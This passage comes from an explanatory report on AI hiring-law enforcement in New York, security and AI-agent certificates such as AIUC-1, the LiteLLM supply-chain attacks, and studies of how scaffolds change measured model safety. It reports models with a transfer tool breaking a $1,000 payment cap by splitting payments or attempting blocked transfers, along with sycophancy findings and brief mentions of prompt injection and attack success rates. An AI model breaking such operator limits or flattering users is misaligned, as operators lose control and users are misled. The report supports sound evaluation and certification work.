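Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports a similarly low crowd-sourced count of 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which later removed them. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who has investigated hiring algorithms, told the news service that companies could escape the law by claiming some human involvement. This slightly overstates the exemption, because having a human merely approve the software's ranking doesn't exempt the tool.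 But it may still describe what employers do, since nobody routinely checks their reasoning.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found the enforcement "ineffective".

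DCWP relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, with invented complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Most of the calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. In 2024 a DCWP spokesperson had said that the city had received no complaints under the law. Given the test results, that looks like weak evidence that applicants had nothing to complain about. Applicants also seldom know why they were rejected, or whether software was involved.

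The Comptroller's staff then reviewed 32 companies that DCWP had already checked. DCWP had found very little wrong, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Nobody had fully investigated these, and one company could account for several, so 17 of the 32 companies did not necessarily break the law. All 32 had published an audit, so they had already accepted that the law covered them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DCWP missed defects in the audits it read, but it can't show how many employers wrongly decided the law didn't cover them.

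DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better tracking of complaints and more technical help in reviewing audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, the change most likely to reach employers that have quietly exempted themselves.

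The fines aren't the law's main weakness. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, which costs at most $500 the first time and between $500 and $1,500 after that. An employer that used a covered tool every day for a year without an audit could owe between about $182,000 and $546,500. For a large company, the chance of being caught probably matters more than the amount.

### Enforcement and new proposals in 2026

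DCWP has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes ten months under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and it has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. This could significantly improve enforcement of Local Law 144, but more staff will help with self-exemption only if some of them look for employers that exempt themselves.

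A bill introduced in the City Council in October would let injured people and nonprofit organisations sue businesses over "unlawful" practices, a term the bill leaves undefined, according to Ballard Spahr's *New York City's Proposed POWER Act* (2026). If courts read the term to include a missing bias audit, applicants would no longer have to wait for DCWP to act, though they would still have to find out that the tool was used. Another pending bill would require outside validation of certain AI models, including for disparate impact, before anyone could sell or deploy them in the city, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Requiring validation before sale would take the decision about scope away from the employer, but a validator who examines a model at that stage can't know what cut-off each employer will later choose.

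### A narrow audit and a self-applied law

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes the law as apparently too narrow in scope to change much of what employers do. "Scope" here can mean what the auditor examines or whom the law covers, and the two problems have different remedies.

A wider audit would fix the first problem. The city could require a separate ratio for each job, calculated at the cut-off the employer actually uses and recalculated when the settings change. Auditors could also compare a sample of recruiters' decisions with the scores they saw. These changes would not affect employers that have decided they are exempt, and might even lead more employers to decide the same, because the audit would be more expensive.

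A broader definition of the covered tools would help with that. Illinois has regulated AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the state's draft rules would require notice whenever AI is used to influence or facilitate a covered decision. An employer would find it hard to argue that a ranking its recruiters open every morning has no influence on them. It would still be the first to judge, however. To change that, the city could make employers register every tool that scores or ranks applicants, with a reason for each one they consider exempt, and then inspect a sample. An auditor can't do this job, since nobody hires an auditor for a tool they believe is exempt. (Vendors who choose which of their agents to have certified have a similar freedom, though usually no law requires them to certify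 any.)

The narrow test has a reasonable defence. Any two auditors with the same data will get the same ratio, and readers can check it against the published counts. Small employers can afford it. A requirement to audit "how recruiters use the score" would need interviews, judgement and probably lawyers, and the agency, which had trouble routing phone calls, might not manage to enforce it at all. The Comptroller's staff could find potential violations in posted audits partly because the law specifies exactly what a posted audit must contain.

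This argument supports the ratio more than the law as a whole. Anyone can check the ratio, but whether the law requires it depends on whether the score counted for more than every other criterion, which hardly anyone can check. The city could also widen the audit considerably by requiring a ratio for each job, which is as easy to compute as a pooled one. Small samples would be a problem, though. The positions in the Stanford study had about 2,350 applications each on average, but if a firm had 15 applicants for one vacancy, each decision would change the ratio substantially. Some pooling is hard to avoid for firms like that.

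## What AIUC-1 and LiteLLM's security certificates covered

Where no law requires a certificate, corporate customers often ask AI vendors for one before signing a contract. The vendor can choose among several schemes and has a say in what the auditor examines. The certificates can seem interchangeable on a vendor's website, but one may cover the company's procedures and another the answers of a single chatbot. This difference mattered in March 2026, when attackers published malware as new versions of LiteLLM, a library that many AI products rely on. LiteLLM's website was advertising two security certificates at the time.

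### What each certificate examines

Corporate buyers commonly ask for SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. Both concern how an organisation protects information, and an auditor could complete either examination without entering a prompt into the organisation's AI product. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on the organisation's controls, such as a rule that two people must approve any change to its software. The controls must be relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to TechInformed's account of guidance from the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The result is an auditor's report rather than a certificate, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". An ISO/IEC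 27001 certificate states that the organisation's system for managing information security conforms to that standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. It covers the AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. A company can follow these routines faithfully and still sell a bad agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certifier first reviews the documents and the management system's design, then evaluates how the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

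HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer contains the trained model and the infrastructure that serves it. The application layer is the software that passes a user's input to the model and displays the answer, including any tools and agents. The usage layer is where people use the result. HITRUST's AI certification covers only the platform and application layers. HITRUST planned to address the usage layer by adding requirements to its general security framework. The certification is also limited to security, so it doesn't cover fairness, consent to the use of data, or whether the system harms individuals. For example, a refund agent could be certified even if it wrongly turned away honest customers.

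BSI's performance assessment, one of the schemes it announced in October 2026, tests the output of a finished chatbot, summarisation tool or document search system for qualities such as correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity. The results therefore reflect the customer's own data, prompts and filters as well as the model. Biometric Update reports that customers receive an evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. A separate BSI scheme, which leads to a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust, assesses how a developer manages a product's risks, so the mark doesn't mean that BSI measured how often the product answers correctly.

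AIUC-1, launched in 2025, applies to AI agents. The table uses invented faults to show how the certificates' coverage of the refund agent would differ.

| Certificate | Object | A fault it could reveal | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's information security | Former employees can still open customer records | The agent accepts forged receipts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI management system | Nobody is responsible for reviewing wrongful refunds | The agent accepts forged receipts |
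| HITRUST's AI certification | Security of the AI application and platform | The agent obeys instructions hidden in a customer's photograph | The clerk approves large refunds without reading them |
| BSI's performance assessment | The output of a finished application | The agent misquotes the refund policy | An outsider with a stolen password can edit the policy |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor submits | A customer can talk the agent into a payment it should refuse | The vendor's other agent, which it did not submit, has the same flaw |

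A vendor could hold all of these certificates, and some combinations make sense. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, for instance, would together cover the company's routines and one of its products. But another certificate helps only if it covers something the others don't, and none of the five rows includes how the shop's customers react.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote AIUC-1 to address risks that older certificates don't cover. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* gives two examples: prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in material it reads, and actions that nobody authorised the agent to take. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, views AIUC-1 favourably but warily.

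The standard groups its controls into six domains. Data and privacy covers leaks and misuse of information. Security covers attacks on the agent, safety covers harmful output, and reliability includes limits on the agent's use of tools. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes accountability controls that include keeping logs and telling users they are dealing with an AI. The society domain covers misuse for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 controls in the January 2026 version, and Zeltser counts more than 50. The number may keep changing, since AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

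Certification starts with choosing which agents to assess. According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, AIUC's team then looks for gaps between the vendor's practice and the standard, and works with the vendor to close them. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. Sensiba also claims that no other agent certification is as technical, which deserves some caution because Sensiba sells these audits. Still, examining the running product goes well beyond what SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

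AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year. For software that changes weekly, quarterly tests are better than annual ones. But Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results. He also warns that companies can use documents alone to satisfy some of the controls under safety and society, where much depends on judgement.

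AIUC has an unusual number of roles in its own scheme. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certified vendors can buy. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations fill these roles. BSI, for example, certifies companies against that standard under accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies. BSI also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, but AIUC accredits it for that work.

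AIUC's founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would lose money if agents it certified caused losses. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but only for losses that the policy covers and someone claims. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses thousands of people a £40 refund each might never cost the insurer anything.

The main uncertainty about scope comes from the word "agent". Zeltser found that AIUC-1 doesn't define it, though later versions may. The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit, and also has discretion over the agent's tools, data flows and setting. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written for Schellman, describes agents as systems that plan, reason and act autonomously, but an auditor's description doesn't bind a vendor. Sensiba begins its engagements by defining the product or agent to assess.

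Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, those with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data. If vendors do this, the undefined term may do little harm. But a vendor in a hurry could submit a refund agent that can only look up orders, then sell a shop one that can also send money, which the auditor never saw. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the certificate uses a vague phrase such as "the agent", he advises them to assume it probably doesn't cover what they will use.

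### Software suppliers and the LiteLLM compromise

A list of tools and data flows can still omit the software that connects them, such as LiteLLM. This free library, run by a company of the same name, lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. If the refund agent's developer uses LiteLLM, every customer's message may pass through it on the way to the model, and it may hold the keys to the developer's accounts with model suppliers. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported that the library had more than 95 million downloads a month.

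Such a supplier can change a deployed agent without bad intent. In July 2026, two releases of LiteLLM broke a cost-saving feature for some programmers using the coding tool Claude Code. The tool's answers stayed correct, but LiteLLM (2026) reports that daily spending by the customers who complained rose to two or three times its usual level. LiteLLM also offers a router that selects which model handles a request, so a certificate might name one model while the router sends some requests to another. LiteLLM went from version 1.83 on 30 March to 1.107 on 21 October, or about ten new versions for each of AIUC's quarterly tests.

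The malicious releases in March came through a supplier's supplier. LiteLLM used Trivy, a security scanner maintained by Aqua Security, to check its software for vulnerabilities before release. On 19 March an attacker published malicious versions of Trivy. LiteLLM's release process ran one of them, and the attacker obtained the credentials to publish software in LiteLLM's name.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. A second followed soon after. Both collected passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. According to TechInformed, the researcher whose firm says it first reported the problem to PyPI noticed it because a bug in the malware caused a crash. Without that bug, the releases might have stayed up longer.

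Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). An NHS Digital alert (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost exactly three hours after the first upload. The longer period is the safer assumption for anyone checking whether they were exposed.

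The stolen data provides the best measure of exposure. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that another firm, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations. The figures agree, but the two firms may have examined much the same data. A link to a domain also doesn't show that anyone used the stolen keys to enter that company's systems. Download figures measure exposure less well, because many of the millions of daily downloads would have been of older, clean versions.

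For the shop, the control path runs from Aqua Security to LiteLLM, then to the refund agent's developer, and then to the agent, which could change as soon as the developer's servers fetched the latest release. The shop has a contract only with the developer and may never have heard of the other two companies.

### The allegations against Delve

When the malware appeared, LiteLLM's enterprise page described the company as certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Two days later, TechCrunch reported that Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing compliance audits, had handled the certification. Delve was already involved in a dispute by then.

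*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published anonymously on 19 March, alleges that the company Delve gave clients ready-made evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance, and sent clients to audit firms that signed without checking. The author claims to work for one of Delve's clients and to have investigated with people at others. The author also admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

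Part of the evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by another compliance vendor, relays the claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports followed identical templates. That alone proves little, since audit reports contain a lot of standard wording. The more damaging claim is that the drafts contained test results before the clients had supplied any evidence, though a draft can't show what an auditor did with it afterwards.

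Delve denies the accusations. It says it doesn't conduct audits or issue fake reports, independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and customers can bring their own auditor. "We have never signed an audit report," the company wrote in a later post that Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes. This answers the charge that Delve formally acted as the auditor, but not the charge that auditors signed what Delve had prepared. On 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, Delve offered its customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which a hired expert tries to break into their systems.

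TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Y Combinator, a start-up investor, has since parted ways with Delve. Its departure doesn't prove the allegations, and no regulator or accounting body is known to have ruled on them. No one has publicly established that LiteLLM's own reports had the alleged defects. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may carry the liability if the certificates they relied on prove flawed.

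### Scope, weak controls or unsound evidence

The public record doesn't support the conclusion that LiteLLM shipped malware because its certificates were fake. The auditor may never have examined the release process, may have examined it and accepted weak controls, or may have relied on unsound evidence. More than one of these explanations could be true.

The case for a gap in scope is plausible but incomplete. SOC 2 criterion CC 9.2 covers vendor management, and the AICPA has said that auditors can use it to report a company whose oversight of vendors isn't working. But a SOC 2 report applies to the system the company describes in it. LiteLLM offered its reports to customers on its enterprise plan, while the malware went out through the free public package. LiteLLM said that its cloud service and official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were unaffected. The report may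 therefore have described a service that stayed secure that day. LiteLLM's vendor list may also have omitted Trivy, since a company that builds its list from contracts and invoices will overlook a free tool. Someone would have to read the system description in the old report to settle the matter.

Weak controls have the best evidence, because LiteLLM described them itself. Dholakia and Jaff name three contributing factors:

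- All steps of the release process shared one environment, so a fault in one step could expose the credentials meant for another.
- The credentials for publishing software were permanent and available throughout that environment.
- LiteLLM had not fixed the version of Trivy it used, so a new version could enter the process without anyone approving it.

All three are ordinary information security matters, which both certificates cover. An honest auditor could still have passed them, because SOC 2 lets each company choose its own controls for meeting the criteria. If LiteLLM's chosen control was to scan every release for vulnerabilities, the auditor would have checked that the scans took place, and the Trivy scan that let the attacker in would have counted in LiteLLM's favour.

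Unsound evidence could explain why nobody noticed these weaknesses. It can't explain why they existed, and it doesn't follow that a rigorous audit would have found them. LiteLLM's next audit offers a partial test of this, since the company replaced its compliance firm. It announced on 30 March that it would recertify with the help of Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and independent auditors. It also rebuilt its release process. On 8 September it published LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, which says that an independent auditor validated the work. (The March announcement had also promised ISO 27001, but the company's data security page now lists only SOC 2 under audits and certificates.)

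Six weeks later, on 21 October, LiteLLM's release process published malware again. The malicious version was on PyPI for under two hours, and the security firm Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's analysis of the cause. In May, an important access key was mistakenly exposed in a public repository. Staff marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it, and the attacker used it in October to gain control of the company's code repositories.

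A second safeguard had weakened shortly before. After the March attack, only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the team had temporarily widened release rights at the start of that week so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes. By then the attacker had stolen credentials from several engineers, and used one account to start the release and another to approve it.

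The October attack makes it harder to blame the March attack on bad evidence alone. The same kind of failure happened again even though the company had a new compliance firm, an independent auditor and a stricter release process. We can't tell from one repetition how much the better audit helped, and it may have prevented other attacks. But any Type 2 report covers only how controls worked during a past period. In this case the period had ended by early September, and the company relaxed its approval rule in October. The forgotten key was exposed from May onwards, possibly during the audit period, so an auditor who happened to check its revocation might have caught the mistake. However, auditors normally test samples and can easily miss one key among many.

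### What AIUC-1 would have changed

LiteLLM is a library, not an agent in the usual sense, but because the term is undefined, the company could perhaps have submitted part of its product for certification. It is more realistic that one of LiteLLM's customers, such as the refund agent's developer, would hold an AIUC-1 certificate.

AIUC-1 addresses suppliers. According to MCP Shield's summary of the update for the second quarter of 2026, the standard made monitoring of third-party access mandatory and kept vendor checks in scope. This makes the audit less likely to miss suppliers entirely, but the developer still chooses which data flows the auditor sees. If the developer describes the connection between its agent and the model as a single step, the auditor may not learn that LiteLLM sits between them.

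AIUC-1 would have helped with weak controls on the developer's side. An auditor who reviews production code and configuration could notice that the servers install the newest version of LiteLLM. A developer that pinned LiteLLM to one version after such a warning would not have installed the March malware automatically. But the auditor would have had no access to LiteLLM's release process, where the three weaknesses were.

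The quarterly tests would almost certainly have missed the malware. A test at a random moment in the quarter had about a 1-in-700 chance of falling within the three hours when the releases were available. Even a test at the right moment might have found nothing, because the malware was designed to steal keys, and the agent could have refused every forged receipt while its developer's passwords were being stolen. Monitoring of third-party access would have been more likely to catch the malware, if the developer was watching for connections to unfamiliar servers.

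AIUC-1's clearest advantage is against unsound evidence, because AIUC tests the agent itself and a vendor can't pass on prepared documents alone. This protection depends on AIUC being strict with vendors whose gaps it has just helped to close. It is weaker for controls that the auditor judges from documents, and for suppliers, which AIUC doesn't test. A developer that checked LiteLLM's security in early March would have found that LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001, with reports available on request. Many vendor reviews require little more, so the developer could have recorded LiteLLM as a checked supplier, and the developer's AIUC-1 auditor could have accepted the record.

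## How the software around a model changes its measured safety

The software around a model, called a scaffold, can change how the model behaves even when the software works as intended, unlike the malicious LiteLLM releases, which harmed other products because somebody had tampered with them. If a model is about equally safe in every scaffold, a certifier can test it once and every company that builds on it can rely on the result. Otherwise, each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models in four set-ups, and the results give some support to both approaches.

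### Six models in four set-ups

The models, all in their February 2026 versions, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each answered the questions in four ways:

- In the direct set-up, the model received the question with standard instructions and answered once.
- In ReAct, the model could reason and use tools for up to five rounds. It had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function for the text of the question.
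- In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could then revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered each separately and combined the answers.

The 2,617 questions came from established safety tests. BBQ tests for social bias, often with a story that doesn't contain the answer, so the unbiased reply is "unknown". TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether the model agrees with a user's stated opinion just to please them. XSTest and OR-Bench, which the study treats as one test, mix harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious.

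This produced 62,808 answers, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers were 2,000 sycophancy responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro that should have come from the newer Gemini 3 Pro. For three of the tests, software compared the chosen option with an answer key. For XSTest and OR-Bench, another model judged the answers. An earlier version of the study had searched for refusal keywords instead, and that method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

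Across all the tests, 75.9 per cent of answers were safe in the direct set-up, 75.1 per cent in ReAct, 75.0 per cent in the multi-agent set-up and 68.6 per cent in map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras had chosen 2 percentage points as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. Only map-reduce differed from the direct set-up by more than that.

### How much of the variation the scaffold explains

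The study also reports how much of the variation in the answers each factor explains. For example, a certifier might ask 100 questions in each of two scaffolds and score every safe answer 1 and every unsafe answer 0. If the first scaffold gives 80 safe answers and the second gives 70, the overall average is 0.75. The total variation is the average squared distance of the scores from 0.75, which is 0.1875. To find the scaffold's part, the certifier replaces each score with its scaffold's average, 0.80 or 0.70. Both are 0.05 from the overall average, so the scaffold's part is 0.05², or 0.0025. The scaffold therefore explains 0.0025 ÷ 0.1875, or about 1.3 per cent, of the variation.

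A buyer might well care about a fall from 80 to 70 safe answers in every 100, but it accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in individual answers. These yes-or-no answers vary so much that almost any difference between groups looks small by this measure.

Gringras found that the choice of test explained 15.1 per cent of the variation and the scaffold 0.5 per cent. The test's share is large mainly because the tests differ in difficulty and in what they count as safe. In the direct set-up, models gave safe answers to 90.8 per cent of the BBQ questions but only 33.8 per cent of the sycophancy questions. The choice of model explained 1.5 per cent, even though Opus 4.6 gave 85.2 per cent safe answers in the direct set-up and Llama 4 gave 67.0 per cent. A small share of the variation is therefore not a good reason to dismiss scaffolds, because the same reasoning would dismiss the choice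 of model.

The format of the answers mattered too. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras asked the same questions with and without a list of options. Without the options, measured safety rose from 94.3 to 99.2 per cent on BBQ, from 79.3 to 85.0 per cent on TruthfulQA, and from 33.7 to 53.3 per cent on sycophancy. These gaps also reflect a difference in scoring, because software scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open ones. A certificate that gives a safety score without the format and scoring method could therefore mislead a buyer who compares it with another system's score.

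### Effects that cancel out

The average effect of scaffolds is small partly because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. This table shows the percentage of answers in which two models resisted sycophancy on the same questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| Average of the two | 30.0 | 31.0 | +1.0 |

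A certifier who saw only the bottom row would conclude that map-reduce makes almost no difference. The average for all five models with valid sycophancy data is just as uninformative, at 33.8 per cent in the direct set-up and 34.2 per cent in map-reduce.

This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. One possible cause is how the models split up the questions. Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its smaller questions about half the time, and Llama 4 did so about a quarter of the time. Both models were more sycophantic when they did. But Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the pattern doesn't prove that the mentions caused the sycophancy.

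Effects can also cancel out across tests. The multi-agent set-up lowered scores on BBQ by 7.6 points but raised them by 4.1 on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy, which helped keep its overall effect at −0.8 points. The fall on BBQ came from questions whose answer was in the text, where accuracy dropped from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. If a shop added a second model to check its refund agent for bias, the agent might start saying it can't tell whether a claim is valid even when the receipt plainly shows that it is.

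Some of map-reduce's poor result comes from the tests' multiple-choice format. When the model split up a question, the smaller questions almost always lost the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, and four of the five models tested recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the lost safety, while Llama 4 recovered none. Customers rarely ask multiple-choice questions, so this part of the loss may not occur in a real product. However, a scaffold that drops answer options could also drop something a product needs, such as the rule that sale items are not refundable.

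### Certifying the model or the configuration

The averages support certifying a model once instead of testing every configuration. ReAct and the multi-agent set-up both stayed within the 2-point margin overall, and ReAct also stayed within it on three of the four tests. Some models were fairly stable across set-ups. Gemini 3 Pro's best and worst set-ups differed by an average of about 6 points on a given test. Certifying a model once would also be cheaper.

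The interactions between model and scaffold support certifying each configuration, and for most purposes this is the stronger argument. A business runs one model in one scaffold, so an average over six models and four set-ups doesn't describe its product. A certifier also can't know that a model is stable without testing it in several scaffolds. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst set-ups.

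The certificate also needs to specify more than the type of scaffold. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, map-reduce as Gringras built it lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a toolkit for making agents, showed the model the original question alongside each smaller one and lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The wording of instructions matters too. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of steps the same and made only the review instructions stricter. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points.

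A model certificate would still be useful for screening. If a model gives dangerous answers in every set-up a certifier tries, a developer can reject it before building anything. A good result would justify testing the finished product, but couldn't replace that test.

### Tests with live tools and permissions

The experiment can't show what happens when an agent can send money or delete files, because its ReAct tools were harmless and the models used them in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. Leaving Opus out reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model, but someone should repeat the work with independent software. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes the broader objection that agents'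 inputs differ from those of models answering test questions, and that agents have many more possible actions.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B with and without tools, under the same instructions and requests. The instructions capped each bank transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment. In one example, a model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but made two payments of $1,000 when it had a transfer tool.

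Without tools, Llama 3.1 never proposed breaking the rules. With tools, it broke or tried to break them in 63 per cent of ordinary requests and 85 per cent of requests that described the payment ambiguously, for example as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B broke no rules on ordinary requests but broke or tried to break them in 76 per cent of ambiguous ones. Both models are old, and the experiment compares a model's written answers without tools to its actions with tools. The results are still a clear reason not to certify an agent on written answers alone.

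Yu and colleagues also ran a version in which the software blocked forbidden transfers. On requests involving arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 per cent of cases. No money moved, so a certifier who counted only completed payments would have recorded a perfect result. That result would be accurate as long as the block stayed in place, so the certificate should list the block as a condition of its validity.

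Newer models' scores also depend on the scaffold. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on 656 tasks, running each in a scaffold associated with its own family and in a shared one, with the same tools in both. For example, an agent that made the right refund still failed if it hadn't first checked that the charge was a duplicate and qualified for a refund. Four models scored 2 to 6 points higher overall in their own family's scaffold, while GLM-5.2 scored 3 points lower.

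GLM-5.2's results also show that a written test can favour the wrong scaffold. When the model only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, it was right 97.7 per cent of the time in its own scaffold and 77.9 per cent in the shared one. When it had to carry out a sequence of actions, it succeeded in 12.1 per cent of cases in its own scaffold and 22.0 per cent in the shared one. These scores measure competence as well as safety, since an agent also fails if it gives up on a legitimate refund.

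*HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could change the success rate of deliberate attacks on the same model more than fourfold. Such differences are hard to attribute to a particular feature of a scaffold. *HarnessSafe* (2026) set every scaffold to its most permissive mode that didn't wait for human approval, but the scaffolds still differed in their access to networks and system commands. Its results therefore describe whole configurations, which is also what a buyer would use.

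### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds can change a model's measured capability even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7 per cent for the model in one scaffold and 99.9 per cent in another.

The scaffold with the lower score, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Each scaffold's best score came from a different setting for how much the model reasons, but when both used the "high" setting, the gap was even wider, at 54.8 against 99.9 per cent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3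 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These scores don't show whether GPT-6 Astra is safer in one scaffold than the other. But they matter to a certifier checking whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, because a test in a weak scaffold could badly underestimate the model's ability. Scores from different scaffolds are also easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, even though the scores came from different scaffolds. ARC Prize now labels each score with the scaffold that produced it.

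### What to record and when to retest

A safety certificate needs to state the system's permissions and operating environment as well as its scores. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) points out that a model without permission to edit files can't cause the same damage as one that has it. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a command that is safe in a disposable test environment may be unsafe in a live one.

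| What the certificate should record | Changes that should trigger a retest |
|---|---|
| The model version that actually answered | A new version, or a router that can choose another model |
| The scaffold's version and the information it passes to the model at each step | A new way of splitting tasks, storing memories or shortening conversations |
| All instructions, including those for reviewing models | New rules or stricter review |
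| Tools, spending limits and access to files and networks | A new tool, a higher limit or wider access |
| Human approvals, automatic blocks and the test environment | Removing an approval or block, or moving to an environment the tests did not represent |

The certificate should state the questions, answer format and scoring method so that a later test can use the same ones. The triggers for retesting are broader than the EU's legal test for a substantial modification, because even a planned change of model could make the old test results wrong.

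Some changes need more testing than others. If a shop gives its refund agent a new payment tool, someone should test the agent with that tool in a realistic copy of the shop's systems. For a routine scaffold update, the developer could rerun a fixed set of questions automatically, and the certifier could check a sample of the results.

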